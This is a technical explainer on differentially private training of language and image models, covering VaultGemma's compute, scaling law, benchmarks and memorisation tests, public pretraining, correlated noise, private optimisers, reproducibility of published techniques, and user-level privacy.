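517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens

6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

The training set contained 13 trillion tokens, and training made about four passes over it. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, about 2,650 times the rule of thumb of 20 for non-private training. Each chip processed about 26 billion tokens, more than the whole model would need under that rule.

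The rule of 20 is an unrealistic baseline for a small model because developers now train small models on far more tokens than it prescribes. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 2 trillion training tokens for Gemma 3 1B, and *Gemma 2* (2024) reports 13 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter model whose dataset VaultGemma reused. The last two columns below are calculated.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOPs |
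|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained by the rule of 20 | 1 billion | 0.02 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 53 trillion | 53,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 480 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

VaultGemma therefore processed about 27 times as many tokens in training as its non-private counterpart. The table understates the compute used for both Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma. Gemma 3 1B learned partly by distillation, imitating the predictions of a larger model that also had to process the text. For VaultGemma, the table leaves out the time lost to clipping.

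With the same compute, the rule of 20 gives a model of about 51 billion parameters. VaultGemma is 51 times smaller, at the upper edge of the range of 10 to 50 times smaller that McKenna and colleagues reported for private training.

Compute limited this run more than the privacy budget or the amount of data did, because a larger batch would still have reduced the noise. At σ = 0.614, increasing the batch size B lowers σ/B almost in proportion. By the formula of Sander and colleagues, the lowest σ/B possible with this ε, dataset and number of steps is about one-fourteenth of the value Google used, and reaching it would take a batch about 45 times as large.

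### Testing the scaling law

Developers normally start with a compute budget and then choose a model to train. Google instead fixed the size at one billion parameters and used the scaling law to find how much compute the model needed and how to divide it among batch size, steps and sequence length. Before applying the law, Google made three changes to the method of McKenna and colleagues.

The first was to model the best learning rate instead of keeping the best of three. For each combination of model size and noise-to-batch ratio, the researchers tried seven rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses. The parabola's lowest point gave the estimated best rate, which need not be one of the seven, and they used it for the runs used to derive the scaling law.

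The second change was to make five separate runs of different lengths for each combination and fit L = E + A/T^α to their final losses. Reading losses from the middle of long runs had made short runs look worse than they are, which would push the law towards more steps and smaller batches than are best.

The third change was to fit the law in two stages. The researchers first used the fitted curves to estimate losses for many numbers of steps, including ones they had not run. They then fitted a second function to these estimates, without assuming a formula, to predict the loss for any model size, number of steps and σ/B.

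VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction. The law has no separate term for batch size. Its main assumption is that σ/B captures the effect of the batch, and the result supports this at half a million sequences per step. It also shows that the law can be used to predict the loss of a compute-intensive private run before the run starts.

One successful prediction is only weak evidence that Google picked the best settings. Several configurations had similar predicted losses, and in the original study many came within 1% of the lowest loss. A prediction error of 1% is as large as the differences among them, so the scaling law can rule out bad configurations but cannot rank the good ones. Testing Google's choice would require training a second billion-parameter model with other settings.

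The run also tested only one part of the law's range. Its σ/B was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, near the low end of the noise levels in the original study. It made only four passes over the data, so it provides little evidence about the hundreds or thousands that the original law recommends for small datasets, where the law's predictions are least certain.

McKenna and colleagues had forecast that a developer could train a billion-parameter model well with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs. VaultGemma matches that forecast in size, but it used about three times the compute, a smaller ε and about 13 times as many privacy units. Each unit is a sequence, not a person, so the forecast for a billion people remains untested. Under the rule for several records, someone whose text fills five sequences has a guarantee of ε = 10 and δ of about 10⁻⁵, and someone with more text has a weaker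 one.

### Benchmarks

The table gives the test scores from the technical report, in per cent. The second column is the score from guessing at random or, on BoolQ, from always answering yes. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives VaultGemma's margin over the second column as a share of Gemma 3's margin.

| Test | No knowledge | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Share of Gemma 3's margin |
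|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (people's motives and reactions) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday practical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 66% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 58% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 39% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 28% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 11% |
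| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 0% |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 looks small on PIQA, at 9 points, partly because guessing between its two options earns half the marks. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, VaultGemma scored less than a third as much as Gemma 3. That fits the long-tail explanation, because trivia depends on facts that few training sequences contain. VaultGemma did no better on BoolQ than a strategy that ignores the question, and barely better on ARC-Challenge.

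Google's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Their example is GPT-2, which OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced in February 2019, more than six and a half years before VaultGemma. GPT-2 leads on three of the six tests both models took, by 13 points on ARC-Challenge, 9 on HellaSwag and 2.5 on PIQA. VaultGemma leads by 5 points on TriviaQA and by less than one on the other two.

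Some of these scores may be unreliable. GPT-2 beats Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge but trails it by 20 points on the easier version of the test, which suggests an error or a difference in scoring. Without ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma averages 46.4 and GPT-2 47.5. The technical report also describes the HellaSwag prompts as having no worked examples, while Google's model card gives the same score with ten. These tests roughly support the description of VaultGemma as "comparable to GPT-2", but "five years" is a generous estimate of the gap.

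VaultGemma had a clearer lead over GPT-2 on recent topics in an independent test. Ramesh and colleagues asked pretrained models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used the automatic judge from their fine-tuning experiments to count the claims that the real article supported.

| Supported claims | AI articles | Science articles | Other Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
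| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| VaultGemma | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

GPT-2's training data could not have covered most of the AI topics, so outscoring it there is easy. The science articles are a more informative comparison because they all date from after 2020. VaultGemma had probably been trained on them and GPT-2 had not, yet the two models were about equally accurate. When Ramesh and colleagues averaged the scores by topic, GPT-2 scored slightly higher. VaultGemma was significantly worse than both non-private Gemma models on all three sets.

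Neither Gemma 3 1B nor Gemma 2 2B is a controlled comparison for VaultGemma. Gemma 3 1B has a newer design, more multilingual training data and the benefit of distillation, so privacy does not explain all of its lead. But VaultGemma processed 27 times as many tokens, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to privacy. Gemma 2 2B used the same data mixture as VaultGemma, but it is larger and trained on only 2 trillion tokens.

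No public model shares VaultGemma's architecture and training sequences but was trained without clipping or noise. A clean test would need two such models, one trained on the same number of tokens to isolate the accuracy lost to private training, and one trained on far fewer to show how much compute a non-private model needs to match VaultGemma.

### The memorisation test

Google also tested for memorised text by taking about a million samples from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens from each, and comparing the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. A match was exact if all 50 tokens were the same, and approximate if the passages differed by at most 10%. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every non-private Gemma model produced some.

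A result of zero in a million doesn't rule out rare cases. If the samples were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, or about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion training sequences. The differential privacy guarantee limits the risk to any one sequence.

The test also can't show that ε had to be as small as 2. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, noise far too weak to give a meaningful guarantee was enough to stop it from learning a fact that appeared once per epoch. A billion-parameter model trained with much less noise than VaultGemma might have passed too.

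Small non-private models also partly pass the memorisation test. Gemma 3 1B memorised less than the larger Gemma 3 models, and when the Gemma team scanned the memorised outputs of all the Gemma 3 models for personal information, they found none. But the test only checks whether a model can complete a passage from its first 50 tokens. It doesn't measure whether someone could detect that a record was in the training data or extract a fact in different words. Private training adds a mathematical guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

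### What one sequence covers

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which Google made by sampling and packing documents. Packing combines several short documents into one sequence and splits long documents across several. The privacy accounting compares the real dataset with one in which a blank replaces a single sequence.

Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, so the same document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. The table uses the rule for several records to calculate upper limits for some examples. A calculation made directly for groups of sequences could give lower ones.

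| Text to protect | Sequences | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short document, sampled once | 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Short document that packing split in two | 2 | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Short document, sampled three times | 3 | 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Short document, sampled seven times | 7 | 14 | 0.0009 |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens, sampled once | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, the guarantee gives almost no protection, although the model may still not have memorised the text. The table includes only the copies that Google's sampling created, so a passage that many websites had already copied would have more copies than the table shows.

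The *VaultGemma* announcement describes the guarantee informally. If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model essentially does not learn it, and its answers resemble those of a model that never saw that sequence. At ε = 2, the probability of any answer can differ between the two models by a factor of up to 7.4. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can usually supply it. VaultGemma can therefore learn useful facts, but it can also learn a private telephone number that appears on hundreds of pages.

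Google's announcement adds that protecting each user would be better where the data show who wrote what, but web text rarely shows this. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, the fixed list of words and word pieces that the model reads, because Google built it without differential privacy for earlier models.

Google suggests fine-tuning VaultGemma on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare and finance. The privacy guarantee of ε = 2 covers only the pretraining text, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model on patients' notes has to protect those notes separately.

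## Public pretraining, correlated noise and other optimisers

Few developers could pay for a run like VaultGemma's. Most private training starts from a model already trained on public data without privacy protection, and applies DP-SGD only while fine-tuning it on sensitive records. This public pretraining has raised accuracy more than any change to DP-SGD itself.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, compare the best private ImageNet results with and without public data. Sander and colleagues trained a network from scratch to 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, a record until a later method reached 39.39%. A network pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private network trained on ImageNet alone (86.7%).

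### Why pretraining makes privacy cheaper

A network that starts from random parameters has to learn everything from the private records, including edges, textures and the shapes of objects, and each step adds to ε. A pretrained network already computes useful features and only has to learn how they relate to the new labels. Many private records produce similar gradients for this task, so their sum is easier to distinguish from the noise. The parameters also need to move less, so training takes fewer steps. The code-completion model described below took about 156 private steps, while VaultGemma took 100,000.

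Developers can cut the noise further by training only some of the weights. For example, a vision Transformer with 85 million parameters might end in a 7,690-parameter layer that turns 768 features into ten class scores. Training only that layer makes the norm of the noise vector about 105 times smaller at the same σ and B. The frozen layers can't adapt to the task, so this works best when the pretrained features already suit it.

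Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 8 have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, so the norm of the noise is 16 times smaller. Each per-example gradient also has 256 times fewer entries, which saves memory.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, explain more exactly why thin matrices help. The gradient of a linear layer is a matrix, and in language models a few strong patterns make up most of it. DP-SGD adds noise of size s = σC/B to every entry. If a pattern's strength (its singular value) is below about s·(n₁n₂)^¼, the noisy n₁ × n₂ matrix carries practically no information about it. This threshold works out to 64s for the full matrix above and 13.5s for one of its adapters, so an adapter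 can pick up patterns nearly five times weaker.

Noise may slow fine-tuning more than it reduces final accuracy. Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With a clipping norm of 10, runs with and without noise ended at a similar validation loss, but the noisy runs took longer to reach it. After DP-SGD adds the noise, their method shrinks the inflated singular values. This step uses no extra privacy budget and takes less than 1% of training time. The method reached the same accuracy in fewer steps, on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

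Private fine-tuning also takes modest compute. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned each private model in about 24 hours on a single A100. On a vision Transformer, Bao and Bindschaedler found that privately fine-tuning all the weights took 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Privately training only the first and last layers took less than half as long as ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

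### Results on images and text

Bao and Bindschaedler trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds per setting. The table gives average accuracy for a vision Transformer pretrained on public images and for a 16-layer wide residual network trained from scratch.

| | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
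| From scratch | 77.6% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 42.5% | – |

Pretraining almost removes the accuracy loss, even at ε = 1. The accuracy loss from privacy is larger than the gap in the second row, because well-tuned networks of this type exceed 95% accuracy without differential privacy.

CIFAR-10 is an easy case, with 5,000 training images per class and everyday subjects. Bao and Bindschaedler also privately fine-tuned a vision Transformer for five epochs on harder datasets. The comparison below shows how the choice of pretrained weights affects the results, but it is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost at any particular ε.

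| Dataset | No privacy | Private, all weights | Private, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.7% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 90.6% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Caltech 256 (objects, 256 classes) | 95.6% | 30.6% | 80.7% |
| SUN397 (scenes, 397 classes) | 84.5% | 43.5% | 67.9% |

When there are hundreds of classes and few images of each, noise across all the weights overwhelms the signal, and training only the last layer works far better. On skin lesions, which look little like the pretraining photographs, private training lost 18 points or more whichever weights it updated. On this task, training all the weights did better than training only the last layer, probably because the features had to change.

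Accuracy losses are smaller in text classification. Dm and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA on four standard tests. The last column gives the figures that Yu and colleagues published in 2022. Their paper and *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, from the same year, first showed that private fine-tuning of large language models works.

| Test | LoRA with DP-SGD noise, ε = 1 | Dm and colleagues, ε = 1 | Dm and colleagues, ε = 6.7 | Yu and colleagues, ε = 1 |
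|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.6% | 88.8% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 89.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 90.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 85.1% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 85.2% |

Facebook's developers reported 90.2% on MNLI and 96.4% on SST-2 when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large without privacy in 2019, so the remaining gap at ε = 1 is little more than a point. Part of the improvement in the table comes from a weak baseline, since on SST-2 the new optimiser beats its own LoRA baseline by 4.4 points but the 2022 figure by only 2.2.

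Accuracy can remain good at even smaller privacy budgets. Mohammady and colleagues reached 87.2% on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base at ε = 0.54, and 87.9% after replacing the Gaussian noise with Laplace noise.

In these tests, a model sorts text into a few categories, which uses skills it already has. Writing code in the style of a particular company is closer to what businesses want from private data. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters, on internal code at the software company JetBrains. They used LoRA of rank 8, batches of 512 and σ = 0.27, which gave an ε of about 30. The last column is calculated.

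| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Private, 80,000 examples | Non-private, 8 million examples | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF++ (overlap with the real code) | 69.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 92% |
| Score from an AI judge | 0.676 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 70% |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.613 | 0.643 | 73% |

Grigorenko and colleagues describe the gaps between the private and non-private models as statistically insignificant. That is doubtful for the last two measures, where the gaps are 0.023 and 0.030 and the stated uncertainties are 0.005 or less. The non-private model also trained on 100 times as many examples, so the table doesn't show how much of each gap is due to privacy and how much to data. A non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples would have been a better comparison.

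The study also tested how well an attacker could tell training code from other code. The chance that the attack ranked a random training snippet above a random unseen one was 90% for the non-private model and 61% for the private one, where guessing would give 50%. The different amounts of data complicate this comparison too. At ε = 30, the formal guarantee allows an outcome to become ten trillion times more likely, so the evidence for protection comes almost entirely from the attack results.

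Private fine-tuning is weakest when the model has to learn new facts, as in the experiments of Ramesh and colleagues with recent Wikipedia articles.

### The dispute over public data

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models privacy-preserving, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning set. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1. A user types his own name and the model completes it with his telephone number, which it memorised during pretraining. The company could truthfully reply that its differential privacy worked as intended, but this is unlikely to reassure him. GPT-2 has in fact memorised this man's number, from a document he once sent to the government.

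The web contains material that people did not choose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat-room messages whose writers probably did not know they had been recorded. GitHub's coding assistant reportedly reproduced a cryptocurrency wallet key that a user had uploaded by mistake, and someone used it to take the money.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on public data can do harm beyond that of publishing it, because a model spreads the information much further. They compare this to collecting a stranger's scattered personal details and posting them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already online. They also doubt that better public explanation of differential privacy would be enough, since people already struggle to understand the guarantee without having to remember that it applies to only some of their data.

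Their second objection is that a test is a poor measure of private learning if a model can nearly solve it without the private data. ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and trucks. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which amounts to ε = 0. Bao and Bindschaedler came across the same problem by accident. While checking another method, they set a record of 97.34% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 by choosing a strong pretrained model and adjusting a few settings.

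Tramèr and colleagues expect private data to resemble web data less than these test datasets do. A large image model that did well on everyday photographs scored 59.6% on PCam, a two-class medical test where guessing gets 50%. In contrast, Berrada and colleagues' private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came within two points of non-private training. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining can carry over to specialised data, but note that nobody trained a private X-ray model from scratch for comparison. The skin-lesion results above suggest that pretraining carries over better to some medical tasks than to others.

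A third objection is that the best results need models too large for a phone or laptop. Users then have to send their own data to a company's servers, so they lose privacy even though the people in the training set are protected. Small models have improved a lot since 2022, which weakens this objection.

Developers can get around the first problem by pretraining with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma, or by restricting pretraining to curated sources and data whose owners have consented. They can also pretrain on synthetic images. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced this last approach and reached 72.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Pretraining on real satellite photographs gave 70.8%, so real images from an unrelated field were no better than artificial ones. Both results are far below the 97.8% that a network reaches after pretraining on everyday photographs, so avoiding sensitive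 web data still greatly reduces accuracy.

### Correlated noise

Without suitable public data, a developer can still try to improve accuracy at the same privacy budget. Standard DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, and this noise accumulates in the parameters. Correlated-noise methods, also known as matrix factorisation, subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps.

Take a run of two steps with clipping norm C = 1. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random draws for one parameter.

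| | Noise in update 1 | Noise in update 2 | Noise in their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ |
| Correlated | z₁ | z₂ − ½z₁ | ½z₁ + z₂ |

With draws of the same size, the model ends up with less noise because it depends on the sum of the updates. But the correlation also helps an attacker, who can add half of the first noisy update to the second to cancel z₁, leaving the second gradient, plus half of the first, plus z₂. A record used in step 1 contributes up to 1 to the first update and up to ½ to this combination, for a total length of up to √1.25, or about 1.12. The correlated draws must therefore be about 12% larger to give the same guarantee.

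After two steps, the summed noise is still smaller with correlated draws. Independent draws of standard deviation 1 give a sum with a standard deviation of 1.41, while correlated draws of standard deviation 1.12 give 1.25. The advantage grows with the length of the run, because each step can cancel a little of the noise from many earlier steps. If the weights follow the same pattern, the standard deviations after 1,000 steps are 31.6 for independent noise and 3.3 for correlated noise.

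This assumes that each record is used only once. If the same record is used in both steps, the sum has a standard deviation of 2.02 with correlated noise and 2.00 with independent noise, so the advantage disappears. Correlated noise works best when a record's appearances are far apart, as they are when training goes through the data in a fixed order.

Independent noise has the advantage that random sampling hides whether a step used a particular record. The table compares independent and correlated noise for one-epoch runs that appeared earlier, an accounting example from Ponomareva and colleagues and the small language model in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*. The figures for correlated noise are calculated for a fixed order, with no benefit from sampling.

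| Run | ε | Noise in the sum of all updates, independent with random sampling | Noise in the sum of all updates, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million examples, 200 steps | 0.59 | 14 | 19 |
| 586,000 sequences, 572 steps | 8 | 11 | 2 |

Random sampling helps most at small ε, so independent noise works better than correlated noise there but worse at larger ε. Developers can combine random sampling with correlated noise by cancelling noise only within a window of recent steps and sampling from records that were not used in that window.

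The fivefold reduction at ε = 8 would not make a model five times better, because later steps already correct much of the early noise in directions where the loss curves sharply, as Lin and colleagues showed for linear regression. Correlating the noise helps mainly in flatter directions, where nothing else removes it. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* chooses the weights accordingly, estimating the curvature from unlabelled public images.

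The main drawback of correlated noise is memory use, because the software needs the noise from earlier steps to cancel it. One noise vector for a billion parameters takes 4 GB, so a window of 100 steps takes 400 GB. That is only 0.2 GB per chip on a cluster like VaultGemma's, but it is prohibitive on a single processor. The software can instead store the random seeds and regenerate the old noise, which takes time, or keep a few running totals in which older noise fades at a fixed rate. Google uses correlated noise for keyboard models that train on people's phones, where random sampling is impractical.

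DOPPLER and DiSK also use the relationship between steps, but they filter the gradients after DP-SGD has added ordinary independent noise, so the privacy accounting stays the same. Dadsetan and Rudzicz point out that each DiSK step takes twice the computation because it needs two backward passes, and that DOPPLER slows early training.

### Optimisers that limit the step

An optimiser can also reduce the damage from noise by limiting how far a noisy gradient can move the parameters. SignSGD, the simplest example, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount, the learning rate η. Researchers often study it as a simplified version of Adam.

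The formula from the section on accuracy shows the difference. With DP-SGD, progress per step is η‖g‖² and the damage from noise is ½η²·s²·tr(H), where s is the noise per coordinate. Training stalls when the two are equal, which happens at

‖g‖² = ½·η·s²·tr(H)

With SignSGD the noise cannot lengthen the step, so the damage is at most ½η²·tr(H) however large s is. The noise instead makes the sign less reliable. If an entry of the gradient is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the sign is right 54% of the time, and at standard deviation 4 it is right 51% of the time. Progress then falls in proportion to 1/s, and training stalls at

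‖g‖² ≈ 0.63·η·s·tr(H)

Halving ε roughly doubles s when σ is above 2. At a fixed learning rate, that quadruples the stalling level for DP-SGD but only doubles it for SignSGD.

Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, proved that this pattern holds with clipping included. If the developer tunes the settings at one ε and reuses them at others, the final loss grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and as 1/ε for private SignSGD. SignSGD trains more slowly at small ε, while the speed of DP-SGD does not depend on ε. Logistic regressions on film reviews and on questions from a programming website matched the predictions, and DP-Adam behaved like SignSGD.

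When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each ε, all the methods performed about equally well. The best learning rate for DP-SGD was proportional to ε, while the best rate for the others hardly changed. In one experiment, DP-SGD did badly at small ε only because the learning rates tried did not go low enough, and adding lower rates restored its performance.

This helps explain the mixed results for Adam. Noise removes the benefit of adjusting each parameter separately, but it also raises Adam's estimates of gradient size. Adam therefore shortens its steps automatically when ε falls, which saves tuning runs but does not make a well-tuned model more accurate. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also drew their evidence from much simpler models than the image network on which Hudişteanu and colleagues found DP-SGD better than Adam.

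### Muon under privacy

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradient over recent steps, then replaces the result with the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal 1, so strong and weak patterns in the gradient produce steps of the same size. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* adds ordinary DP-SGD clipping and noise before this calculation, so the privacy guarantee does not change.

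The paper's main theoretical result is that the average clipped gradient equals the true gradient times a positive number, plus an error in direction that depends on how much individual gradients differ from their average. Muon ignores the gradient's length, so only the error in direction affects it. That error can still be large. In the earlier example with points 0, 0 and 10, the clipped gradients cancel at 0.5, and Muon would stop there too.

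Noise is harder to suppress with Muon, because equalising the singular values gives a pattern that is pure noise as much weight as a real one. In theory, equalising them could help or hurt. For matrices with 384 rows, the width of the language model in the experiments, the privacy term in the bound could be about 4.4 times smaller than for DP-SGD if the gradient's strength is spread evenly over many patterns, or about 4.4 times larger if a single pattern dominates. Both figures assume the loss is equally smooth in the two geometries.

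In the experiments, private Muon was about as good as the alternatives. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it had the lowest average loss at every batch size except 10,000, but the difference exceeded the variation between runs only at the smallest and largest batch sizes, 64 and 25,000. DP-SGD may also have been at a disadvantage, because at batch sizes of 256 and above its best learning rate was the highest one tried.

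On the 30-million-parameter language model, Muon's lead in loss at small batches was at most 0.09. Muon's best loss was 6.51, worse than DP-Adam's 6.33. At their best batch sizes, all four private optimisers finished within 0.25 of one another, whereas Muon and SGD differed by 0.9 without privacy. Every result is from a single run.

### Which improvements held up

Papers on private training often report a new record on one dataset with one network. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 techniques for training private image models. They reproduced the published results of all 11, but only seven consistently gave improvements in other settings. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset.

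| Technique | Held up? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches with a large σ | Yes | Better in a wide range of settings |
| Several altered copies of each image | Yes | 71.7% → 77.8% at ε = 8; 52.8% → 56.1% at ε = 1 |
| Blending those copies together | Yes | 71.7% → 78.5% at ε = 8 |
| Changing the order of layers | Yes | 71.7% → 74.1% at ε = 8; 52.8% → 53.0% at ε = 1 |
| Hand-designed image features | Yes | 4 points better than altered copies at ε = 1, 6 points worse at ε = 8 |
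| Pretraining on synthetic images | Yes | 72.5% at ε = 1 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer, the normalisation layers and 1% of the other weights | Yes | Caltech 256: 42.6%, against 80.7% for the last layer alone |
| An extra normalisation layer | No | 1 point better alone, 1 point worse with reordered layers |
| Normalised clipping | No | MNIST: 98.14%, against 98.15% for ordinary clipping |
| Mixed ghost clipping | No | No better on one Transformer, 2.3 points worse on another |
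| Fine-tuning the first and last layers | No | Similar to or worse than the last layer alone |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Changing the order of layers gained only 0.2 points at ε = 1, which is within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning a small share of the weights passed because it beat full fine-tuning on the three datasets in the original paper, but it did much worse than last-layer training on three new ones. Mixed ghost clipping is a faster way to calculate the same clipped gradients, so it should not change accuracy, and the 2.3-point loss probably comes from some other difference between the runs. Normalised clipping did achieve its other aim, which was to leave one fewer setting to tune. Bao also helped to invent the blending method that the study judges favourably.

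Combining techniques rarely gave the sum of their separate gains. Altered copies and reordered layers together reached 78.1%, only 0.3 points more than altered copies alone. Training with the copies took 11 times as long as plain DP-SGD and 94 times as long as ordinary training.

Some of the disappointing results are probably due to chance. At ε = 8, the 500 from-scratch runs on CIFAR-10 differed only in their random seeds, and their accuracies ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%. Many papers report only one to three runs, so a gain of one or two percentage points may be due to chance. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who runs the same fine-tuning method ten times and reports the best three runs as a new technique. Under a common rule of thumb that compares averages and standard deviations, the fake technique counted as an improvement in 36% to 40% of the private trials. A paired statistical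 test reduced this to between 15% and 19%.

In private training, choosing the random seed that gives the best result also breaks the privacy guarantee, because the seed determines the noise. An attacker who can work out the seed can subtract the noise and see the clipped gradients.

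## What keeps private training from large-scale use

An organisation that trained a large language model privately on its customers' data would need large batches and many passes over the data, each step would be slower, and the model would still be weaker than one trained the ordinary way. Experiments on public datasets usually leave out two further problems. The guarantee has to protect each person rather than each document, and there are far fewer people than documents. Tuning hyperparameters uses up privacy budget as well as compute.

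### Counting people instead of documents

Suppose a company has ten million users and five trillion tokens of their text. Each user then has 500,000 tokens, or nearly 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. If each sequence is a privacy unit, the number of units N is about 10 billion. But ε grows in proportion to the number of records a person contributes, so a guarantee of ε = 4 per sequence becomes almost ε = 4,000 per user. To protect users at ε = 4, the company has to make each person one unit, which reduces N to ten million.

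More text per person does not reduce the noise when privacy is protected per user. Suppose each step draws 10,000 users at random. For each user, the software averages the gradients of some of that person's documents, clips the average to length at most C and adds it to a sum. It then adds noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum and divides by 10,000. The noise in each entry of the update has standard deviation σC/10,000, whether the company uses one document per user or a thousand.

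Extra documents can still help indirectly if a user's documents produce gradients in very different directions. The average of G such gradients can be up to √G times shorter than a single gradient, so the company can lower C, which reduces the noise. If the documents are all alike, the average is as long as a single gradient and there is no gain.

The scaling law of McKenna and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a smaller N raises the loss. At ε = 4, the predicted loss is 2.81 with ten million units and 1.23 with a billion, which means the model gives a hidden word an average probability of about 6% and 29%, respectively. With ten million units, the best model has 49 million parameters, and compute beyond about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (the saturating compute budget) hardly improves it. That is about 1/800 of the compute VaultGemma used, so a company with ten million units could not make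 up for its lack of data by buying more processors.

The law's assumption of fresh text at every pass holds here because the recommended run uses a quarter of the text the company has from each user. It draws each user about 240 times, at one sequence per draw, which comes to about 124,000 tokens per user.

### Fine-tuning with user-level privacy

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways to protect users. The first is user-level sampling, described above. The second, example-level sampling, limits each user to G examples, runs ordinary DP-SGD on those, and adds enough noise to protect all G of a user's examples together.

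Charles and colleagues calculated the exact privacy loss of example-level sampling and found that ε grew almost linearly with G in the settings they checked. This kind of sampling had looked hopeless because the standard conversion makes ε grow exponentially with G. Their analysis accounts for the fact that the number of a user's examples in each batch is random and usually far below G, so an attacker has to distinguish pure noise from noise shifted by that random number.

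They then fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on Stack Overflow posts. They had pretrained it without privacy on web text, after removing text that overlapped with the fine-tuning data. The Stack Overflow dataset has 135.8 million examples but only 342,477 users, so protecting users rather than examples makes N about 400 times smaller. Private fine-tuning beat the pretrained model at every ε and compute budget they tried. User-level sampling was at least as good as example-level sampling throughout, and its advantage was largest at small ε and with more compute.

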